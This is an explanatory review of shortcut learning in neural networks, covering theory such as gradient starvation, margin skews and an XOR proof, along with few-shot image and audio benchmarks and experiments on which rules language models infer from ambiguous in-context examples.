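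Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined the term precisely in *Gradient Starvation*. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. This happens in the linear model above, whose response to the second feature is b²/(a² + b²). Raising a from 1 to 4 while b stays at 1 cuts that response from 1/2 to 1/17. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy on two classes, if two features differ in strength and the same examples contain both. The "features" in the proof are mathematical directions in the network's response to the data, and they need not correspond to properties such as colour or shape. Hermann and colleagues point out that the strength of such a direction also combines predictivity with availability.

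The effect can appear abruptly after a small change in the data. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them by a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did several standard changes to the architecture and the optimiser.

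The evidence from images is uneven. In one test, a network had to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using pictures whose colour also indicated the label. It got 91.1% right in training and 23.7% right when the colours mostly indicated the wrong label. But the dataset's designers had made 25% of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted 80 to 90%. Colour was therefore the more reliable feature in training, and relying on it made good use of the data.

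CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a better example because the label, hair colour, is directly visible in the picture. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise blond hair reached an average accuracy of 94.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 40.4%. A penalty on large outputs, which stops an easy feature from removing nearly all the error that drives training, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%, though the researchers had tuned four settings to achieve this.

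Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate their view with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to follow the arrows or to play chess. They argue that learning the arrows is harmful only because nothing then pushes the network to learn chess, although every page contains the information.

### Two reasons why exceptions may not be enough

Gradient starvation and simplicity bias both depend on the shortcut being easier to learn than the intended feature. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models use a spurious feature even when it has exceptions and the intended feature is perfectly predictive and just as simple.

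Suppose a classifier separates cows from camels using two features. The animal feature is 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background feature is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the very long run, gradient descent with cross-entropy tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. A cow on grass requires w_animal + w_background ≥ 1, and a cow on sand requires w_animal − w_background ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are 1 for the animal and 0 for the background, however rare the cows on sand are. A model trained for long enough should therefore ignore the background.

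Real cows vary in appearance, and this creates what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. They found that separating more pictures takes larger weights, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs. They do not explain why, but suspect that larger samples contain more unusual, difficult examples. Suppose that classifying every picture by the animal takes weights of total length 10, while classifying only the few exceptions takes weights of length 2. A background weight of 1 gives every ordinary picture its margin at once. It also subtracts 1 from each exception, which then needs a margin of 2 from the animal and weights of about length 4. The combination has length √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, which is far less than 10. (This rough calculation ignores any ordinary pictures that the smaller weights get wrong.)

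Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the background weight. If r is the length needed for the exceptions divided by the length needed for all the pictures, then

1 − 2√r ≤ w_background ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are very rare and r is 0.01, the background weight is at least 0.8, whereas at r = 0.9 it is at most 0.11. The bounds are uninformative for r between about 0.25 and 0.5. A weight near 1 is dangerous because changing the background from grass to sand reduces the margin by about 2, and the margin may be only 1.

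The other reason is statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a finite time. In the four-point example, suppose 95% of the animals appear on their usual background. The first step then raises the background weight by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for every 1 it adds to the animal weight. Later steps can correct this, but the gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's relative influence fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. For these four points and an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy, the background weight levels off at ½·ln(0.95/0.05), or 1.47, while the animal weight keeps growing logarithmically. The background weight is about 24% of the animal weight at t = 1,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000.

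A model in that state still recognises a cow on sand, though at t = 1,000 it would fail if the background signal were five times as strong as in training. This skew alone therefore does less harm than a large geometric skew.

In a real network the two skews usually occur together. To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training picture, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Exact duplicates do not change which weights separate the pictures, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced set, in tests with handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

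### What happens after the easy feature has been learned first?

A very wide network changes so little during training that a fixed table of similarities between examples describes how it learns. This table, the neural tangent kernel, shows how much an update on one example changes the output for another. Its eigenvectors are patterns across the examples, and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. With squared error, the error in a pattern after training time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. If one pattern has 16 times the eigenvalue of another, then by the time training has removed 95% of the error in the faster pattern, it has removed only 17% of the error in the slower one.

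Speed alone would not matter if training continued until both patterns were complete. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that in a linear network the imbalance can persist. They model the training data as clusters of points, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a direction is

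w = π / (σ² + π)

where π is the share of examples that lie in that direction and σ² is the spread within the clusters. Let 95% of the examples lie along the shortcut and 5% along another direction. With no spread, both weights are 1, and the imbalance in numbers has no effect. With σ² = 0.1 the weights are 0.90 and 0.33, and with σ² = 1 they are 0.49 and 0.05. In the last case, the minority direction has about a tenth of the shortcut's influence even at the best possible solution for squared error.

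Lim and colleagues criticise Hermann and colleagues' theory for assuming small noise, because that assumption removes the spread that makes frequency matter. Their result also limits the maximum-margin explanation, since the majority direction still dominates under squared error, which does not increase margins indefinitely. They prove that a very strong penalty on outputs brings a cross-entropy model to the squared-error solution, which still uses the shortcut.

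Their evidence from real networks is weaker. On Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut aligned better with the patterns the kernel fits quickly than the true labels did. But they chose the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions, and they computed the kernel from that same network. Strong alignment therefore partly reflects the fact that the network had already learned those labels.

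Networks can also learn a shortcut that is rare in the training data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern to a few training pictures from one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 pictures. One kind of pattern was fixed random noise covering the whole image, at three strengths. At the highest strength, which spanned the full range of pixel brightness, one to three altered pictures were enough to make networks noticeably more likely to predict that class whenever the pattern appeared. Small patches in a corner generally had less effect, which fits the role of availability. No picture from another class contained these patterns, so they had no exceptions despite being rare. In a further test with natural contexts such as autumn scenery, ten pictures had a significant effect in five of nine trials.

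### A proof with a harder intended rule

In the strongest theoretical result, a network ends up with the less reliable rule even though it could have learned the perfect one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar study inputs made up of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, 1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither of these numbers predicts the label by itself. The third number equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, so it is less reliable than XOR but easier to use. The remaining numbers are random noise.

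The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step uses a random batch of examples, and here no example is reused. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training into three phases.

In the first phase, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on the third number takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so the two can reinforce each other. In the second phase, the weights for both rules grow by a roughly constant factor at each step, but those for the third number, the spurious feature, start about √d times larger, or ten times larger when d is 100. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction almost always equals the third number.

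The third phase takes up most of training. The network now has large margins on ordinary examples, so they contribute little to the gradient. This slows the growth of the spurious feature and nearly stops the growth of the XOR signal. The exceptions still produce large gradients against the shortcut, but there are too few of them to overcome it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. This takes roughly as many steps as the same network would need to learn XOR if the third number carried no information. In one version of the theorem, it happens even with much more data.

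The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions must vanish as the inputs get longer. The reason is visible in the growth of the spurious weight, which in the third phase is proportional to

1 − λ − ψ(γ), with ψ(γ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ))

where γ is the average margin on ordinary examples. Growth stops when γ reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). With vanishing exceptions, training ends before that point. With a constant share, the weight can overshoot it and start to shrink, which gives the XOR signal room to grow.

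There is no proof yet for a constant share. In simulations with d = 100 and ten hidden units, though, the XOR signal overtook the spurious feature when λ was large enough. Some units learned XOR after about 500 steps, while the others still used the third number. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model of a single unit, in which XOR always overtakes the spurious feature eventually. The table applies their formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.01, with the learning rate of 0.05 from the simulations. Its count starts once the spurious weight has levelled off.

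| Share of exceptions | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Steps until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | about 250 |
| 1% | 0.091 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | about 8,100 |

If the simplified model is right, a network takes longer to learn the intended rule when exceptions to the shortcut are rare, but it can still learn it, so a network that seems to rely on a shortcut may only have stopped training too early. But the model leaves out interactions between units, which cause much of the difficulty of the full problem.

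### Does randomness help?

Another recent theory suggests that small batches can help a network escape a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) treats each training example as a player that can push the network towards the shortcut or towards the intended feature. A player's payoff is the drop in the network's error on that example, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. In this model, gradient descent on the whole dataset settles on the shortcut, while minibatch SGD settles on the intended feature. Smaller batches also reduced the shortcut bias in the paper's experiments with coloured digits.

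This does not contradict the XOR theorem, in which the shortcut wins under minibatch SGD, because LaBonte and Muthukumar assume batches so large that each one gives nearly the same gradient as the full distribution. Their theorem therefore does not cover the randomness that Li and colleagues consider helpful. The XOR result is also better supported, because its proof follows an ordinary network from its random starting weights, whereas Li and colleagues assume from the outset that the network contains two separate parts, one for each feature.

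Two sets of experiments found opposite effects of adding noise to the inputs. Li and colleagues found that random noise added to the coloured digits made networks rely more on colour, while Yang and colleagues found that noise reduced reliance on their rare patterns. Both results make sense if noise mainly damages whichever feature is weaker. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for the table of similarities between examples. A signal whose strength β is below the noise level σ disappears from the table's leading patterns, while a stronger one keeps a squared overlap of 1 − σ²/β² with its original pattern. For a signal four times as strong as the noise, that overlap would be 94%. Colour covers the whole digit and survives noise that blurs the digit's shape, but noise easily obscures a pattern present in only a few pictures.

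## Why does learning from few examples make the ambiguity worse?

A small training set often contains no examples in which the intended feature and a misleading one predict different labels. Some irrelevant features match every label by chance, and some real correlations look perfect because the training set includes none of their exceptions. A few more examples remove most of the chance matches, but exposing a shortcut that rarely fails can take hundreds.

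### Chance matches

Suppose somebody gives each of n pictures one of two labels. Each picture also has m yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the label, such as whether a fence is visible. Treat every feature as a fair coin, tossed separately for each picture. A given feature then agrees with all n labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. It disagrees with all of them equally often, which is just as useful to a classifier, since "no fence" can stand for "cow". The expected number of irrelevant features that predict every label is therefore

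m · 2 · 2⁻ⁿ = m · 2^(1−n)

With 10,000 irrelevant features, about 20 match ten labels perfectly by chance. A learner that picked at random among the features that fit would choose the intended one about one time in 20. Each extra example halves the expected number of chance matches, so with twenty labels it falls to 0.02. Even with a million features, 21 examples bring the expected number below one.

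If the features depend on each other, the average number of chance matches stays the same, but the spread around it changes. Suppose the 10,000 features form 100 groups of 100 that always appear together, as a fence, a gate and a gravel path might. The average for ten examples is still about 20, but 82% of training sets would contain no chance matches and the rest would contain 100 or more.

Dependence between the examples makes the ambiguity even worse. If all five cow pictures come from one outing and all five camel pictures from another, the weather, light and camera stay the same within each outing. For features like these, ten pictures give only as much information as two, and half of such features differ between the outings and so separate the animals perfectly.

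Treating each feature as a fair coin is also an assumption. A feature present in only 10% of pictures rarely matches a balanced set of labels, and on average only about 0.1 of 10,000 such features would match ten labels. But a network can combine features. Fair-coin features can be paired in about 50 million ways if there are 10,000 of them, and for about 95 of those pairs, the rule "exactly one of the two is present" (or its opposite) would fit even twenty examples. A bias towards simple rules helps because it favours rules that use a single feature.

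### Exceptions that have not turned up

In Waterbirds, the background matches the label in 95% of pictures. If n pictures are drawn independently, the probability that none is an exception is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.60 for ten pictures and 0.006 for a hundred.

| Examples | Expected chance matches among 10,000 features | No exception to a 95% correlation | No exception to a 99% correlation | No exception to a perfect correlation |
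|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 5 | 625 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 100 | practically none | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |

With twenty examples, almost no chance matches remain, but a 95% correlation still looks perfect more than a third of the time. A learner needs 59 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception to a 95% correlation, and 299 for a 99% correlation. If the correlation is perfect, no number of examples will show an exception. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) note in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* that more examples identify the right feature only if the features are sufficiently decorrelated.

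The same numbers show why a learner's initial preferences matter so much when examples are few. Ten pictures without an exception slightly favour the animal rule, because that outcome is certain under the animal rule and has a probability of 0.60 under the background rule. This changes the odds by a factor of only 1.7, so a learner that initially favoured the background rule by ten to one would still favour it by six to one. A single exception among the ten would change the odds by a factor of about 32, and the same learner would then favour the animal rule by three to one.

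These figures also assume that the pictures are independent of one another. If exceptions come in batches, such as twenty pictures from one farm with a sandy yard, a small sample is more likely to miss them all.

### How few-shot classifiers work

Few-shot image classifiers get most of their knowledge from earlier training. Researchers first train a network on many labelled pictures of some base classes, then give it a small task with new classes. Each task has a support set, which contains a few labelled pictures of each new class, and a query set, which contains other pictures of the same classes for the network to label. A "5-way 1-shot" task has five classes and one labelled picture of each.

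*MetaCoCo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts few-shot methods into three families. Fine-tuning methods train a new final layer on the support set. Metric-based methods compare each query picture with the support pictures. Meta-learning methods train a model on many small tasks beforehand, so that it needs only a few training steps to learn a new one.

The prototypical network, a metric-based method, is the easiest to analyse. It turns each picture x into a list of numbers z(x), its representation, and averages the K support pictures of each class c into a prototype:

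p_c = (1/K) · Σ z(x)

The classifier gives a query picture the label of the nearest prototype. Suppose the representation has just two numbers. One is a for cows and −a for camels, and the other is b for grass and −b for sand. If every support cow stands on grass and every support camel on sand, the prototypes are (a, b) and (−a, −b). A cow on sand lies at (a, −b). Its squared distance is 4b² from the cow prototype and 4a² from the camel prototype, so the classifier mislabels it if b is larger than a. This result doesn't depend on the number of support pictures, only on how strongly the representation encodes each feature, which the earlier training determined.

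In *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested how much the earlier training matters. They cropped photographs by hand to remove most of the background, then trained prototypical networks on whole pictures, cropped ones, or a random mixture. The table gives accuracy on new classes with five support pictures per class.

| Earlier training | Tested on whole pictures | Tested on cropped pictures |
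|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 52.7% | 56.8% |
| Cropped pictures | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Mixture | 59.2% | 65.0% |

The mixture added 6.5 percentage points on whole pictures without any change to the test tasks. But the gain depends on the method, and the mixture made almost no difference on whole pictures for a classifier that learned the base classes in the ordinary way (62.9% against 62.7%). Cropping also makes the object larger in the frame, so the background may not explain the whole effect.

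Pretrained networks differ in the same way. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a linear classifier trained on 512 Waterbirds pictures could identify the kind of bird and the background from each of two networks' representations. With DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, it identified the bird about 95% of the time and the background about 65%. With ResNet-50, the figures were about 85% and 81%. A few-shot learner that uses DINOv2 therefore starts with a strong bias toward the bird, while one that uses ResNet-50 starts with almost none.

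### FewSTAB

Ordinary few-shot benchmarks draw support and query pictures at random, so a shortcut that works for most pictures of a class raises the score. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, built a procedure called FewSTAB that selects conflict examples from existing collections. A captioning model describes every test picture, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives as attributes, such as "green", "water" or "man". An attribute counts as spurious for a class if some pictures of the class have it and others do not. To make a task, FewSTAB then follows these steps:

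1. Pick five classes at random and one spurious attribute for each.
2. Fill the support set with pictures that have their own class's attribute and none of the other four.
3. For the query set, find pictures that lack their own class's attribute but have one that belongs to another class.
4. Among these, choose the pictures with the fewest other common attributes, since a classifier could use those instead.

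If the support vases are blue and the support bowls are green, for example, a green vase makes a good query picture.

Zheng and colleagues trained ten few-shot methods on three collections, all with the same kind of network. They scored each method by its accuracy on the worst of the five classes in each task, averaged over 3,000 tasks. This measure is so strict that guessing would score only about 9% with 15 query pictures per class. The table averages their results over the ten methods.

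| Collection | 1 shot, random tasks | 1 shot, FewSTAB | 5 shots, random tasks | 5 shots, FewSTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet (varied objects) | 22.3% | 15.1% | 43.9% | 28.8% |
| tieredImageNet (varied objects) | 27.9% | 15.6% | 52.0% | 25.9% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 35.7% | 26.5% | 58.9% | 44.1% |

Every method did worse on the FewSTAB tasks in every collection, with one shot or five. Going from one shot to five raised the average score on both kinds of task but widened the gap between the two averages, from 12 to 26 percentage points on tieredImageNet.

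Shortcuts learned in the support set don't explain the whole gap. When Zheng and colleagues kept their way of choosing query pictures but drew the support pictures at random, the five-shot gap on miniImageNet fell from 15.1 to 6.7 points. Some of the selected query pictures are probably just hard to recognise. The 8.4 points that disappeared are better evidence of shortcut learning, because they depend on which attributes the support pictures shared.

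A conflicting attribute does more harm than a missing one. On miniImageNet, query pictures that lacked their class's attribute produced a gap of 5.1 points, while those that also had another class's attribute produced a gap of 13.3 points. This fits the prototype calculation, in which a query with a neutral background lies nearer to its own class whatever the values of a and b.

The attributes are unreliable, since two captioning models agreed on only about a third of them for miniImageNet and tieredImageNet. But the ranking of the ten methods hardly changed when the researchers switched models, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than any single gap.

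Evidence on remedies is mixed. Zheng and colleagues tested IFSL, which is designed to remove the influence of context during few-shot learning. With five examples per class, it raised one method's FewSTAB score on miniImageNet from 49.5% to 52.7% and left another's almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that IFSL made little difference to any of the four methods they tried it with on MetaCoCo, a collection of 175,637 web photographs with labelled contexts such as "dog on grass".

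### SpurAudio

Researchers can control the background more exactly in sound recordings, because they can mix it in themselves. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) combined 38 kinds of foreground sound with backgrounds 8 decibels quieter, assigning four backgrounds to each kind. Pig sounds, for instance, appear with church bells, an idling engine, rain or a siren. After people had checked the mixtures, 16,378 five-second clips remained.

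The test uses eight kinds of sound that the networks did not train on, such as coughing, chainsaws and crows. In same-background tasks, the support and query clips of a class have the same set of backgrounds. In shifted tasks, the pairings of class and background change, and different classes can share backgrounds. The table gives average accuracy on 5-way tasks for three methods with a ResNet-12 network.

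| Method | 1 shot, same backgrounds | 1 shot, shifted | 5 shots, same backgrounds | 5 shots, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 59.5% | 55.5% | 79.3% | 68.9% |
| R2D2 (fits a regression to the support clips) | 59.4% | 55.6% | 79.6% | 66.2% |
| DN4 (compares local parts of the clips) | 66.6% | 64.4% | 84.1% | 78.4% |

Across two small networks and all the methods tested on them, going from one example per class to five always raised accuracy on the shifted tasks, but in 42 of 45 cases it raised accuracy more when the background matched. The gaps between matched and shifted accuracy are less certain with one example per class, since many are no larger than the variation between training runs.

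Accuracy on query clips with the background removed was between the same-background and shifted results. Clean clips should be easier to recognise, so the higher accuracy with a matching background suggests that the methods were using it. Making the background louder widened the gap. Abu Ayoub and colleagues describe this as a stronger spurious correlation, but loudness changes how available the background is, not how often it occurs with the label.

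They then replaced the small networks with large pretrained audio models, kept these models unchanged, and applied different few-shot methods to their representations. With five shots and a model called CLAP, the prototypical network scored 95.3% on same-background tasks and 87.0% on shifted ones. Proto-LP, which spreads labels through groups of similar query clips, scored 97.4% and 95.7% with the same model. A third method scored 13.7 points lower on shifted tasks than on same-background ones. The choice of method therefore made a large difference even when the representation stayed the same. The pretraining data may also have included the test sounds, in which case the sounds were not new to the models.

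Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain the differences by geometry. They found that background noise changes the length of a representation more than its direction, so methods that compare only directions should be more robust. Their results support this only in part. Baseline++, which compares directions, lost 8.7 points with CLAP, slightly more than the prototypical network. Methods that consider all the query clips together lost the least. They have extra information, because the unlabelled clips show which sounds resemble each other across different backgrounds.

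### Why do more shots not close the gap?

The prototype example shows why accuracy and the gap can both grow with more support pictures. With one picture per class, the prototypes are so noisy that the classifier cannot use any feature well, including the shortcut. Averaging more pictures removes noise from both the background and the animal.

In a numerical example, the representation has 100 dimensions, each with random variation of standard deviation 1. In one version the animal is the stronger feature (a² = 3, b² = 2), and in the other the background is (a² = 2, b² = 3). As before, all support cows stand on grass and all support camels on sand. The table shows the approximate two-class accuracy on query pictures.

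| Support pictures per class | Usual background, either version | Swapped background, animal stronger | Swapped background, background stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 89% | 60% | 40% |
| Unlimited | 99% | 67% | 33% |

When the animal is the stronger signal, more pictures improve accuracy on both kinds of query, but the gap between them grows from 16 points to 29 and then 31. The FewSTAB averages and most of the SpurAudio results follow this pattern. More pictures make the classifier worse on swapped backgrounds when the background is the stronger signal.

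Varying the backgrounds closes the gap in this example. If half the support pictures of each animal show grass and half show sand, the background averages out of both prototypes, and the classifier correctly labels a typical cow on sand even when b is much larger than a.

### Keeping several answers open

Most few-shot methods return one classifier, even when several fit the support set. In *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) argue that a small dataset can be too ambiguous to determine a single classifier, even with the best possible prior, and that a learner should be able to propose several.

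Their method extends MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for starting weights θ from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. For each practice task, MAML takes one or a few steps of gradient descent on the support set,

φ = θ − α · ∇L(θ, support set)

where L is the loss and α the size of the step. It then adjusts θ so that the resulting weights φ do well on the query set. A given support set always leads to the same φ. Finn and colleagues' version, PLATIPUS, learns a distribution over starting weights. For a new task, it draws several values of θ and takes the gradient steps from each, so different draws can end in different classifiers.

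The experiment used CelebA photographs and attributes such as wearing a hat. In the practice tasks, the positive pictures shared two attributes and the negative ones had neither. In the ambiguous test, the five positive support pictures shared three attributes. Any two of the three could define the task, so there were three possible readings. Coverage is the average number of readings that at least one sampled classifier matched.

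| Method | Coverage (at most 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.00 | 89.0% |
| MAML with random noise added to its steps | 1.89 | 84.3% |
| PLATIPUS, less varied samples | 1.59 | 88.3% |
| PLATIPUS, more varied samples | 1.94 | 87.8% |

PLATIPUS nearly doubled the coverage with little loss of accuracy, whereas plain noise reduced it more. Each classifier is scored against the reading it fits best, so the accuracy figures do not measure how often a user would get the right answer. If the three readings are equally likely to be the intended one, a coverage of 1.94 means that at least one sampled classifier matches it about 65% of the time, compared with 33% for MAML, though someone must still identify that classifier.

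The disagreement is useful because it shows that the examples leave the task ambiguous, and it can help decide which example to label next. A single classifier that relies on the background would not reveal this ambiguity. *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2018) presents a related method that can represent more complicated kinds of uncertainty.

Sampling can only produce interpretations to which the learner already assigns some probability. PLATIPUS had learned from its practice tasks that pairs of facial attributes define a task, so it would probably not produce a rule based on the brightness of the photograph. Finn and colleagues also acknowledge that PLATIPUS's estimate of uncertainty is crude and may work less well when some tasks are much more ambiguous than others.

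### When is a good prior enough?

People can often recognise a new kind of object after seeing a few examples, which Luo and colleagues attribute to years of visual experience. A learner with the right prior could do the same. This argument is strong for irrelevant features that fit the examples by chance. If earlier experience narrows 10,000 candidate features to 16, including the intended one, six examples leave about 0.5 irrelevant features that fit, on average. Without that experience, the learner needs fifteen examples to reduce the average to 0.6.

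A prior helps with a real correlation only if it ranks the intended feature above the shortcut, because support examples in which the two agree don't change the odds between them. The prior can get this ranking only from earlier tasks in which the same kind of conflict arose and the labels matched the intended feature.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this condition directly. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to read a sequence of labelled Waterbirds pictures and classify a new one without changing its weights. In ordinary training sequences, the new picture came from the same biased collection as the labelled ones, so training rewarded the network for using the background. The network also memorised the task, and its worst-group accuracy was essentially the same with 512 labelled pictures as with two.

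The researchers then shuffled the dimensions of the representation differently in each sequence, so the network had to use the labelled pictures. They also chose the new pictures so that birds and backgrounds were unrelated, but left the bias in the labelled pictures. On a version of Waterbirds with an artificially strengthened background signal, the network trained with both changes did much better than one trained with shuffling alone, because it had learned from the practice questions not to rely on the background.

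That lesson did not carry over to new tasks with other spurious features. When the researchers trained a network on many artificial tasks with different spurious features, it generalised perfectly to new tasks made in the same way. On tasks that might have been generated differently, its success depended on how severe the spurious correlation was. Choosing a particular pretrained network is not a general solution. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) compared many of them on small training sets and found that none was consistently the most robust. It also found that some methods that improve robustness with plentiful data failed to do so with little.

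## Which rule do language models infer from ambiguous examples in a prompt?

During in-context learning, a language model reads a few labelled examples in its prompt and then labels a new input, without changing its weights. If the examples fit more than one rule, the model's choice depends on preferences it acquired in earlier training. A prompt can also describe the task in words, so the model doesn't have to infer the rule from the examples alone.

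### Film reviews and restaurant reviews

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave models a prompt containing eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The labels could stand for the sentiment of the review or for its subject. The researchers then asked for labels on 1,200 examples where these two features pointed to different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often the answers followed each feature. They averaged the results over three random sets of examples.

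They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which was also trained to follow instructions. On the film and restaurant prompt, text-davinci-002 labeled 92.4% of the conflict examples by sentiment, compared with 56.1% for davinci. When sentiment conflicted with more superficial features, such as a review's length or its final punctuation mark, both versions labeled by sentiment at least 92% of the time.

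The two versions, davinci and text-davinci-002, differed more on tasks with pairs of texts. In one prompt, the labels could record either entailment or the kind of document the sentences came from, such as government reports or fiction. On the conflict examples, davinci followed the kind of document 88.5% of the time and text-davinci-002 34.1%. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, davinci chose the label that matched the correct answer on 38.2% of conflict examples and text-davinci-002 on 73.4%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. The versions also had different pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction training.

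On a task about toxic comments, davinci and text-davinci-002 both scored close to 50%, which could mean that they had no preference between the features or that they were guessing. Guessing is plausible because, even when half the examples in the prompt were conflict examples labelled by toxicity, only 51.1% of davinci's answers and 57.5% of text-davinci-002's followed toxicity.

### What moves a model to the other rule?

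Si and colleagues tried four ways of steering the models towards a chosen feature:

- **Conflict examples:** eight of the 16 examples became ones on which the two features disagree, labelled by the chosen feature.
- **Label words:** meaningful words replaced 1 and 0, such as "movie" and "other".
- **Instruction:** a description of the rule came before the examples.
- **Explanations:** a fixed sentence after each example gave the reason for its label.

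The table shows how often the models followed three alternatives to sentiment, without help and with each kind of steering.

| Alternative to sentiment | Model | No help | Conflict examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | davinci | 43.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 22.4% | 74.2% |
| Film or restaurant | text-davinci-002 | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
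| Length | davinci | 1.6% | 64.8% | 69.3% | 2.2% | 37.9% |
| Length | text-davinci-002 | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Final punctuation | davinci | 1.7% | 26.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 31.4% |
| Final punctuation | text-davinci-002 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |

Almost any help led text-davinci-002 to label reviews by subject instead of sentiment. But the instruction made davinci label by subject about half as often.

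Ambiguity can't explain the punctuation results. With eight conflict examples in the prompt, the sentiment rule matches only half of the 16 labels, no better than guessing, while the punctuation rule matches all of them. Yet text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 98% of the time. Telling it to check for an exclamation mark raised its use of the punctuation rule only to about 15%.

Across all the tasks, explanations worked best for steering text-davinci-002 towards an alternative feature, with an average gain of 33.8 percentage points. Conflict examples produced an average gain of 21.1 points, slightly less than label words or instructions. For length and punctuation, the label words came with a short question such as "Length?", so part of their effect may come from the question acting as an instruction.

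Si and colleagues think these results suggest that in-context learning may partly work by recognising a familiar task, instead of working out the rule from the examples. This fits the results for reviews, since sorting reviews by sentiment is a standard exercise, unlike sorting them by punctuation. They also suspect that models find some features hard to detect, such as whether two sentences share the same words. A model that can't detect a feature will ignore it, however clearly the examples point to it.

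### People, models and an ideal learner

Tamkin and colleagues built a test called AmbiBench to compare language models with people. Each sentence in the test has two features, either of which could determine whether the answer is X or Y. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The six features come in three pairs: human or animal subject with indoor or outdoor location, religious or secular leader with "he" or "she", and proper noun with negation.

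In one experiment, the prompt had two examples that fit either feature, and an instruction that either named the right feature or didn't. When the instruction named it, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two large models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close to this, but the other models did poorly.

In another experiment, the instruction did not name the relevant feature, and the learner saw up to 20 examples and was told the correct answer after each one. The two features varied independently. The first example leaves one possible rule for each feature, and each later example has an even chance of ruling one out. The chance that both rules still fit is 1 in 16 after five examples and about 1 in 500,000 after 20.

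Tamkin and colleagues compared the models with an ideal Bayesian learner that guesses until the examples identify the rule and makes no mistakes afterwards. This standard is slightly lenient at the start, because while two rules remain possible, they agree on half of all new sentences, and a truly ideal learner would get those right.

All the models and the 96 human participants scored well below the yardstick. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the humans, although Tamkin and colleagues warn that the participants may have been tired or distracted.

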